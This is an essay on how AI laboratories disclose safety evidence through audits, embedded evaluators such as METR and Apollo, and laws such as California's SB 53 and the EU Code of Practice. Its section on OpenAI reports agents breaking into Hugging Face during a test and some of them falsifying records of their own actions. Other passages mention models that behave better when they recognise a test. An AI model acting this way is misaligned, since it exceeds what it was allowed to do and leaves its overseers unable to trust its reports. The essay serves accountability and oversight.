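Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues had already set out a detailed plan for controlled disclosure in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They want outside auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. Auditors could interview staff and examine the inside of models, training processes, governance records and how a company allocates its computing power. They would look for deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

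The audit would cover the whole company, including models that never go on sale. Part of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a stricter confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive to hand over, but readers would then have to trust the summary as well.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit. At level 1, which was best practice at the time, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, accept fewer of the company's statements on trust and consider risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. At levels 3 and 4, auditors would take still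 less for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. A company determined to deceive its auditors might therefore succeed for now, and readers could place too much confidence in an audit if the auditors don't state its level.

An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. This would have helped readers of METR's spring review, which did not apply to the newer Mythos Preview.

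To limit conflicts of interest, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", using government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies.

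The plan is weaker on auditors' financial independence. Brundage and colleagues say that ways of making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit should be "urgently explored", but they do not choose one in their main recommendations. The paper's 48 authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. All three organisations could get more work if laboratories adopted the plan.

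Companies could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. In practice, that line is hard to hold.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let three researchers from AI safety nonprofits jointly investigate the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

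OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. The researchers then sent OpenAI a report with questions about how it had assembled the data. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, the researchers pointed out that the data were incomplete, and they received a fuller set of transcripts only on their third visit, on 15 and 16 August. They published ten days later.

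The extra visits corrected a mistake about one of the ringleaders. The agents' messages often contained the word PHASEONE, which the researchers took to mean a phase of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was part of the name of an agent that had organised much of the group's work. If they had published after the two planned days, their report might have included the mistake.

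Even the six-day assessment left large gaps. The scope agreed with OpenAI excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which makes access less useful if the agents are unreliable. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

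OpenAI had agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of the review, but it could remove any other non-public information from their public report. Their private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in public, so the researchers had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures. The researchers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its other feedback. They stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they mention in the text.

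They admitted in a footnote that they had worried "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement as they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They still stood by their claims and conclusions.

A worry like this would tend to make a report milder, so readers can be fairly confident in the damaging findings that remained, including that about 700 agents joined the attack and that some agents learned to falsify records of their own actions. The report's praise deserves more caution. The researchers called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and OpenAI "very forthcoming". Both remarks may be fair, but reviewers hoping to be invited back would also have reason to make them.

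### What METR disputed in Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, and its reviews have become more useful as METR has explained more about how it conducted them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. METR read the unredacted text, assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, and tried to mark which of its own conclusions depended on private evidence, so that readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

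In the spring, METR reviewed the February report and accepted its conclusion about automated research but not its evidence. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, the second taking account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. It also explained how the versions differed, so readers could see what effect the criticism had.

According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, METR again questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report in October but affirmed that the risk was low. METR needed access to the private version to find that the August report understated the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below a factor of two, but its private central estimate was only just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than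 too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed two.

Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but outsiders could not tell from the public report how close Anthropic was to its own threshold for stronger protections. METR could point this out without revealing any training method, which is the main advantage of controlled disclosure.

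### The dispute over publication

Companies had long controlled much of what evaluators could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

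In September, Amodei promised that embedded evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two unnamed people told Reuters. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring embedded evaluators from working at more than one laboratory at a time.

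The fear had some basis. METR has disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But both proposed measures would weaken a review. Employees may not speak freely to an evaluator accompanied by a minder, and an evaluator who can work at only one laboratory has more to lose by offending it.

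Anthropic replied that Reuters did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operated. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Companies and evaluators could still disagree about what counts as confidential, because details that reveal a model's design may also show how dangerous it is.

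Anthropic had already named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, promised access "comparable to an employee's". It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On the same day, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their demands that frontier AI companies not own or govern evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. The researchers also want evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from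 retaliation. By October the letter had more than 200 signatures.

### What the evaluators obtained

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and broadly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

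METR is the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. In its February report, Anthropic admitted substantial uncertainty in only one category, which includes biological weapons, so this is an unfortunate place for the company to keep a veto. It could have reserved the right to remove dangerous details without controlling an evaluator's whole report.

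OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of Apollo's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own. The table compares both sets of terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

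| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Talking to staff | The company encourages staff to share information, except on certain subjects | Freely only with pre-approved staff | Pre-approved researchers |
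| What the company may remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and some architecture details | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about it | What kind of information is missing, and whether removing it was justified | How it affects the conclusions | Whether it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

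Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, which is the standard Sam Altman promised in September. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids it from publishing any results about such models, so the public will learn nothing directly about the models outsiders know least about. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, which could still influence the company.

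Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could prevent Apollo from repeating a rumour as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a way to delay an accurate report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the report's conclusions.

METR is to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will choose its own priorities within agreed limits. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported that OpenAI acknowledged the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

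Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of them could talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluation, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. The published terms support him on both points.

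### Employees who talk to evaluators

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him denying that he ever shared OpenAI's intellectual property.

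OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also claimed the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company had suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security officers examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher.

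Outsiders cannot tell who is right. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also to talk honestly when they fear their employer. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI could have given them one privately without exposing its secrets.

Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem. The trade secrets law described earlier offers them little help, because it protects confidential reports to government officials and lawyers, and a METR researcher is normally neither. An embedded evaluator's contract could protect them by listing the few subjects that are off limits and allowing good-faith conversations about everything else without penalty. Anthropic's instructions to its staff come close to providing such a list, since they encourage sharing with METR except in certain categories, including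 model architectures.

### Paid, admitted or connected

Critics object that laboratories choose, admit and sometimes pay the people who judge them. Faculty is the clearest case. Anthropic will fund its work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to AFP. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. This seems hard to reconcile with the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the laboratory. Faculty could still do excellent work, but a favourable report from it would be weaker evidence than one from an organisation without such business.

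OpenAI's relationship with Goodfire raises similar questions. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of independence.

Evaluators that refuse payment can still depend on a laboratory for access. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and has raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources. It took no fee for the Hugging Face review, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It cannot buy access to an unreleased model, so it still needs the company's invitation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes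 at a cost". METR's footnote shows that that dependence can affect even a reviewer with its own money.

Personal ties are harder to assess. David Sacks and others have questioned METR's independence because of its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is evidence against favouritism, but not all of it hurt the company. The finding that AI was speeding up research faster than Anthropic had said undermined its risk report, but also supported Amodei's case for slowing the industry down. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which helps its credibility. A second review by people with no ties to Anthropic, and preferably some scepticism about AI risk, would help more.

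Public funding would end evaluators' dependence on the laboratories for payment. Anthropic itself says that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. But a government could use its funding to pressure evaluators. A fixed levy on the laboratories would be safer if it were paid into a fund that neither they nor a minister controlled.

If a regulator assigned the evaluators, companies could not choose their own, and there is good evidence from another industry that this can work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with auditors who measured factory pollution in Gujarat, India. The factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund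 and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment alone would achieve. Far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model than can measure smoke from a chimney, and random assignment would help little if only two organisations were competent to evaluate one. A regulator that could compel access would also address METR's worry about whether it will be invited back, which payment reform would not.

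Evaluators can record dissent in their reports without any new law. If an evaluator and a laboratory disagree about a redaction, the evaluator can say so in the report, as METR's agreement with Anthropic allows. Evaluators can also disclose disagreements among themselves. According to Brinsa, METR attributed its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration to most of the staff who worked on it, so readers knew not to assume that everybody agreed. Readers can't tell from recorded dissent who is right, but it makes it harder for a company to present a contested conclusion as settled.

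### What chips and proofs can verify

Technical methods could reduce the need to trust evaluators. A secure computing environment is an area of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. A laboratory could load its secret model into one, and an evaluator could add secret test questions. The processor would run the test and release only the score and a signed record that includes a hash of the program it ran. This would hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the laboratory, which therefore couldn't train its next model on them. Outsiders would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

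A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. Let *w* be a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), *x* a set of test questions and *y* the score. The laboratory first publishes a commitment to *w*, much like the hashes of Anthropic's software flaws. It then proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy

score(*w*, *x*) = *y*.

The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of this statement. A laboratory that lied about the score would have a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

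These proofs are still slow. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in "zkLLM" (2024) that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, a thousand proofs would take more than ten days on the same equipment. Frontier models are generally much larger.

Neither method can show that the laboratory ran the right test. Suppose the laboratory proves that a model gave no usable advice on weapons in 1,000 attempts. The questions may have been clumsy, and an expert might have got an answer on the third try. The laboratory may have run 20 tests and proved only the most favourable result. The model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual, or the laboratory may have tested a different model from the one its staff use every day.

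An evaluator could prevent some of this by choosing the questions after the laboratory commits to its weights, and by randomly checking that the answers staff receive come from the same model. But a proof cannot show that 1,000 questions cover the ways a skilled person might misuse a model. Someone who understands both weapons and models still has to choose the questions, and outsiders have to decide whether to trust that person.

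## What critics and laws require laboratories to disclose

METR, Apollo and the other evaluators work inside American laboratories with the companies' permission, which the companies can withdraw. Critics want binding duties instead, and several legislatures have begun to impose some. These demands differ mainly in whether everyone, a few qualified reviewers, or a regulator would see the evidence.

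### A proposal from Oxford

In May 2026 Vishwarupe and three other computer scientists at the University of Oxford proposed a rule for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible, which they call an "evidential inversion". Other scientists can usually download the code and repeat the test when a paper reports that a program is better at recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. But if a laboratory reports that its model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons, readers may get only a few paragraphs, without the test protocol or the reason for choosing a particular threshold.

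Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave AI developers an average score of 40 out of 100. The index covers much more than safety tests, so the average is only indirect evidence for their argument. More relevantly, the index also found that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained to refuse certain requests may look safer on a test that repeats them than on a test with new ones.

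Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in their paper, state exactly which model version they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three disclosure tiers for each claim.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public (the default) | Everyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | A strong but qualified conclusion |
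| Restricted | Nobody outside the laboratory; the authors explain why | Background information only |

A claim in the restricted tier could stay in the paper, but the authors could not use it to justify releasing a model or to show that the model was above or below a danger threshold. Reviewers could challenge the authors' choice of tier.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the controlled tier with an invented paper, which claims that a model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about weapons of mass destruction. The panel accepts the claim with three caveats, from which readers can judge how far to trust the result without seeing the prompts. The AI model that scored the answers disagreed with human judges in about 8% of a sample of 200, the testers did not let the tested model work as an agent, and nobody checked whether it recognised that it was being tested.

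This would not take much time. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of the panel's time for each paper, and their trial would cover at most five papers per conference. Finding panel members would be harder, because few people know enough about these tests, and many of those who do have worked with the laboratories.

The proposal's main weakness is that NeurIPS can only set rules for its own papers, while a laboratory can publish a system card on its own website without any conference's approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that laboratories want the prestige of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but companies evidently don't need that prestige to release a model. The rule is more useful as a standard that legislators and journalists could apply to safety claims wherever they appear.

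### Testing the rule on an assurance and a warning

OpenAI said its o3 model was below the "high" threshold for biological danger. Under the Oxford rule, it could publish the harmless test questions and show the dangerous ones to a confidential panel. If it refused to show the dangerous questions to anyone, it could still report the scores but could not cite those scores as a reason to release o3.

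That seems right, because a company that can't show its evidence can wait or run another test whose results it can show, though it should seldom have to do either. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that a live test of whether a model helps with weapons might be too dangerous even for confidential review, but they also propose sending claims about such weapons to a government institute equipped for chemistry and biology. If such an institute can handle the material, very few assurances belong in the restricted tier.

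The rule also covers warnings that a model has crossed a threshold, such as OpenAI's announcement in September that Astra had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had let nobody outside examine its evidence, a scientific paper should not treat the announcement as an established result. But the rule would be too strict as a guide to action on warnings like this one, because a hospital doesn't need an established result before it takes a precaution as simple as updating its computers.

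If governments ignored every warning that outsiders could not review, they could also reward secrecy. A company with alarming results could weaken the case for stopping its own model by withholding the evidence from reviewers.

The rule needs an exception for warnings before anyone uses it outside a conference. Even if nobody can review a warning, it can justify precautions that are easy to take and reverse, as well as an urgent demand to see the evidence. An assurance that nobody can review should still not support a release. The rule should also apply in full if OpenAI cited the same secret evidence to ask Congress to restrict its competitors.

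### What everyone can read

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require frontier developers to publish safety information. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and post a report before they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

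Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A system card can serve as the report, so a laboratory that already publishes good ones has little extra work. Readers can check whether the company published what it should have and whether its account is consistent with its framework, but they still can't repeat its tests.

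The law lets a company cut passages from its public documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), another law firm, notes that the company must describe the nature of each cut, justify it, and keep the full version for five years. A laboratory may therefore withhold a passage from the public for purely commercial reasons, but an investigator can later check its justification against the original.

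SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban covers warnings as well as assurances, so a company that invented a danger to win favourable rules would break the law. The ban and the duty to keep full versions together let California's attorney general compare what a company said with what it knew. METR made that kind of comparison when it found that Anthropic's August report understated the speed of its research, although it is debatable whether a statement about research speed counts as one about catastrophic risk.

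The penalties are small. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and Anthropic takes in about that much revenue every eight minutes. Only the attorney general can sue. Bad publicity would probably worry a large laboratory more than the fine.

A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so what developers commit to in their frameworks matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%.

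These criteria are demanding for a young industry, and scoring companies against them involves judgement. But some weaknesses would matter under any criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something, and fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them another reason to make vague ones.

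Companies can also keep their stronger promises out of the legal document. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, and takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic may have wanted more precise wording in a document that carries penalties, but readers still need to know which document contains a promise before assuming that California can enforce it.

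New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. It raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations, which is still tiny for these companies.

### What qualified reviewers would see

An audit can test claims that readers of a published report must take on trust, such as whether safeguards are switched on or redactions are justified. Illinois went further than SB 53 by including annual audits in its own law, SB 315, and California passed audit laws in 2026. An auditor who checked where Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were running might have noticed long before eleven months had passed that they were off for contractors.

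Annual audits suit procedures better than models, because laboratories replace a frontier model within months. Audits also require people with the expertise to do them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, support California's approach of letting companies design their own safeguards while public bodies verify the results, but they say the state will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate. The report's own list of contributors shows how few people have that expertise. Since working on it, one has joined the Californian agency that receives the companies' reports, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

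The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026, relies on voluntary audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks the controls
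- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

The accord could improve safety inside the companies, but none of these layers gives the public or a regulator any evidence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, which leaves each company to choose its own. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

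Amodei now wants binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he explained that Anthropic had first supported transparency laws because nobody knew enough about the risks to write more specific rules, but argued that AI now needed something like aircraft inspections. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework that Anthropic published at the same time would require the largest developers to publish risk reports at least every six months and bring in an independent evaluator.

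In November Dario Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Mynavi News reports that companies would have to assess a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. But Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the plan as sharing key sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it.

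That is reasonable for the material itself, but the law would also have to require publication of the evaluator's conclusion. Otherwise, a legislator would still have only the company's word. thezvi supports independently audited risk reports but asks who would decide what they must contain and whether they are good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game.

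Amodei's plan to let governments block models that lack adequate safeguards has a similar problem. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, objected that the plan depends on methods for measuring a model's abilities, which are still being developed. He is right that officials can't enforce a threshold they can't measure. But they could require disclosure in the meantime, and the evidence would help them design the measurements.

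Amodei suggests modelling embedded evaluation on bank supervision. Bank examiners have powers that METR lacks, because the law requires banks to open their records to examiners. But American banking law keeps most examiners' findings secret from depositors and investors. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, and its customers did not know about them. If a law copied this model without requiring evaluators to publish their conclusions, people could end up relying on a laboratory that its evaluators distrusted.

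### What regulators learn in confidence

Some of the most important information goes to the state but never reaches the public. SB 53 requires large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. Without this duty, a laboratory could avoid scrutiny of its strongest model by not releasing it. But the state receives only summaries, which can be accurate and still omit the most alarming result.

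The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a company can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, then receives the company's safety framework and a detailed report on each covered model.

| Rule | What the public sees | What a public authority sees | What a laboratory may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
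| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports, usually within 15 days | Redacted passages from the public; from the state, the full evidence unless an investigator obtains it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents | Incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | The full framework and model reports; incident reports within two to 15 days | Much of the detail from the public, very little from the AI Office |

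The AI Office can therefore check an assurance more thoroughly than California can, but European citizens may get to read less than Californians do. European fines are also much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its current rate. However, the duties underlying the Code concern models that a company puts on the European market, so a laboratory could argue that they don't cover a model used only by its own staff.

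Companies object that every government office that holds their secrets gives thieves another target. They have reason to worry, since hackers stole confidential vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency in December 2020, and some of these later appeared online. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that California exempts incident reports from public records requests but lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. State officials could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive evidence on the company's premises and keeping only their own conclusions, but the state would need qualified staff.

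A regulator may never learn of an incident, even if it keeps secrets well. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody has suggested that the damage approached $1 billion. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the break-in, unless the agents' falsified records counted as that kind of deception.

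About 400 scientists have called for a registry of AI incidents, which could include cases like this. It would make claims about how often they happen easier to check. Outsiders can't tell now whether agents attack targets they weren't assigned once in a thousand long tasks or once in ten million. To calculate a rate, a registry would need a common definition of an incident and the number of tasks in which one could have occurred. In 2027, California will begin publishing annual summaries of the incident reports it receives, but the summaries will leave out details that identify the companies, so readers won't be able to compare one company with another.

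If AI companies reported incidents to a registry, those that monitor their agents most carefully would have the most to report and might look the most dangerous. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe events from pilots and others, and regulators generally do not fine people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. NASA removes names before it publishes the reports. An AI registry could similarly reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and increase them for companies that hide incidents. It could also withhold technical details until developers had fixed the flaw that an agent exploited.

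In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues doubt that slowing AI down is worth the drawbacks but want the government and the public to see more of how far laboratories have automated AI research. They favour measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared dangers never arrived, which gives another test for disclosure rules. Quarterly figures with published counting rules would pass it, but a permanent inspection team in every company might not.

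Congress could replace the different state rules with national ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for legislation to improve when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. They will inherit the debate over the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill that Bullock considered stronger than Anthropic's leaked draft. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and protection for AI company employees might win enough votes to overcome a presidential veto, though he is more confident of support for better security against Chinese spying.

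States might have to give up some of their own powers in exchange for a federal disclosure law. In 2025 the writer Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, proposed a federal bill in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It would require large developers to disclose how they test for dangers and how they intend their models to behave. It would also bar certain state AI laws for three years. A single disclosure rule would be cheaper to follow than 50, but if the federal rule proved too weak, the states would have to wait three years to fix the problem.

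### Claims a company has already made

Two older areas of American law apply to safety claims, though neither mentions AI. Under one of them, advertising law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. If an advertisement refers to tests, the company must have tests that support the claim. The FTC demands stronger evidence when a false claim would do more harm, so a company should need more evidence to say that a model is safe than to say that it writes well.

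The advertiser must have this evidence ready for the regulator but doesn't have to publish it. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was only 53% accurate on general text in independent tests. The FTC could similarly examine a laboratory's claim that a chatbot was safe for children, without making the laboratory publish its test questions.

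This duty applies more clearly to claims made to customers than to warnings made to legislators, which may count as political speech. The claim must also be specific enough to test. "Our model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons" qualifies, but "we take safety seriously" probably doesn't. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has often done with privacy policies. A company that advertised its commitments under the White House accord and then hired no outside auditor could therefore face a legal problem, even though the accord is voluntary.

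Securities law now also imposes a stronger duty on Anthropic. If the registration statement for its share sale contained a materially false or misleading claim, investors who bought those shares could sue without proving that the company intended to deceive them. For later statements, investors generally have to show that the company knew a claim was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

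Calling a claim an opinion does not always protect a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that tells investors it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Even if the belief is sincere, the statement may mislead investors, because they would expect the company to have some basis for it. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that told investors it believed its safeguards worked could mislead them if it had never tested the safeguards, or if it did not disclose that they had failed most of its tests.

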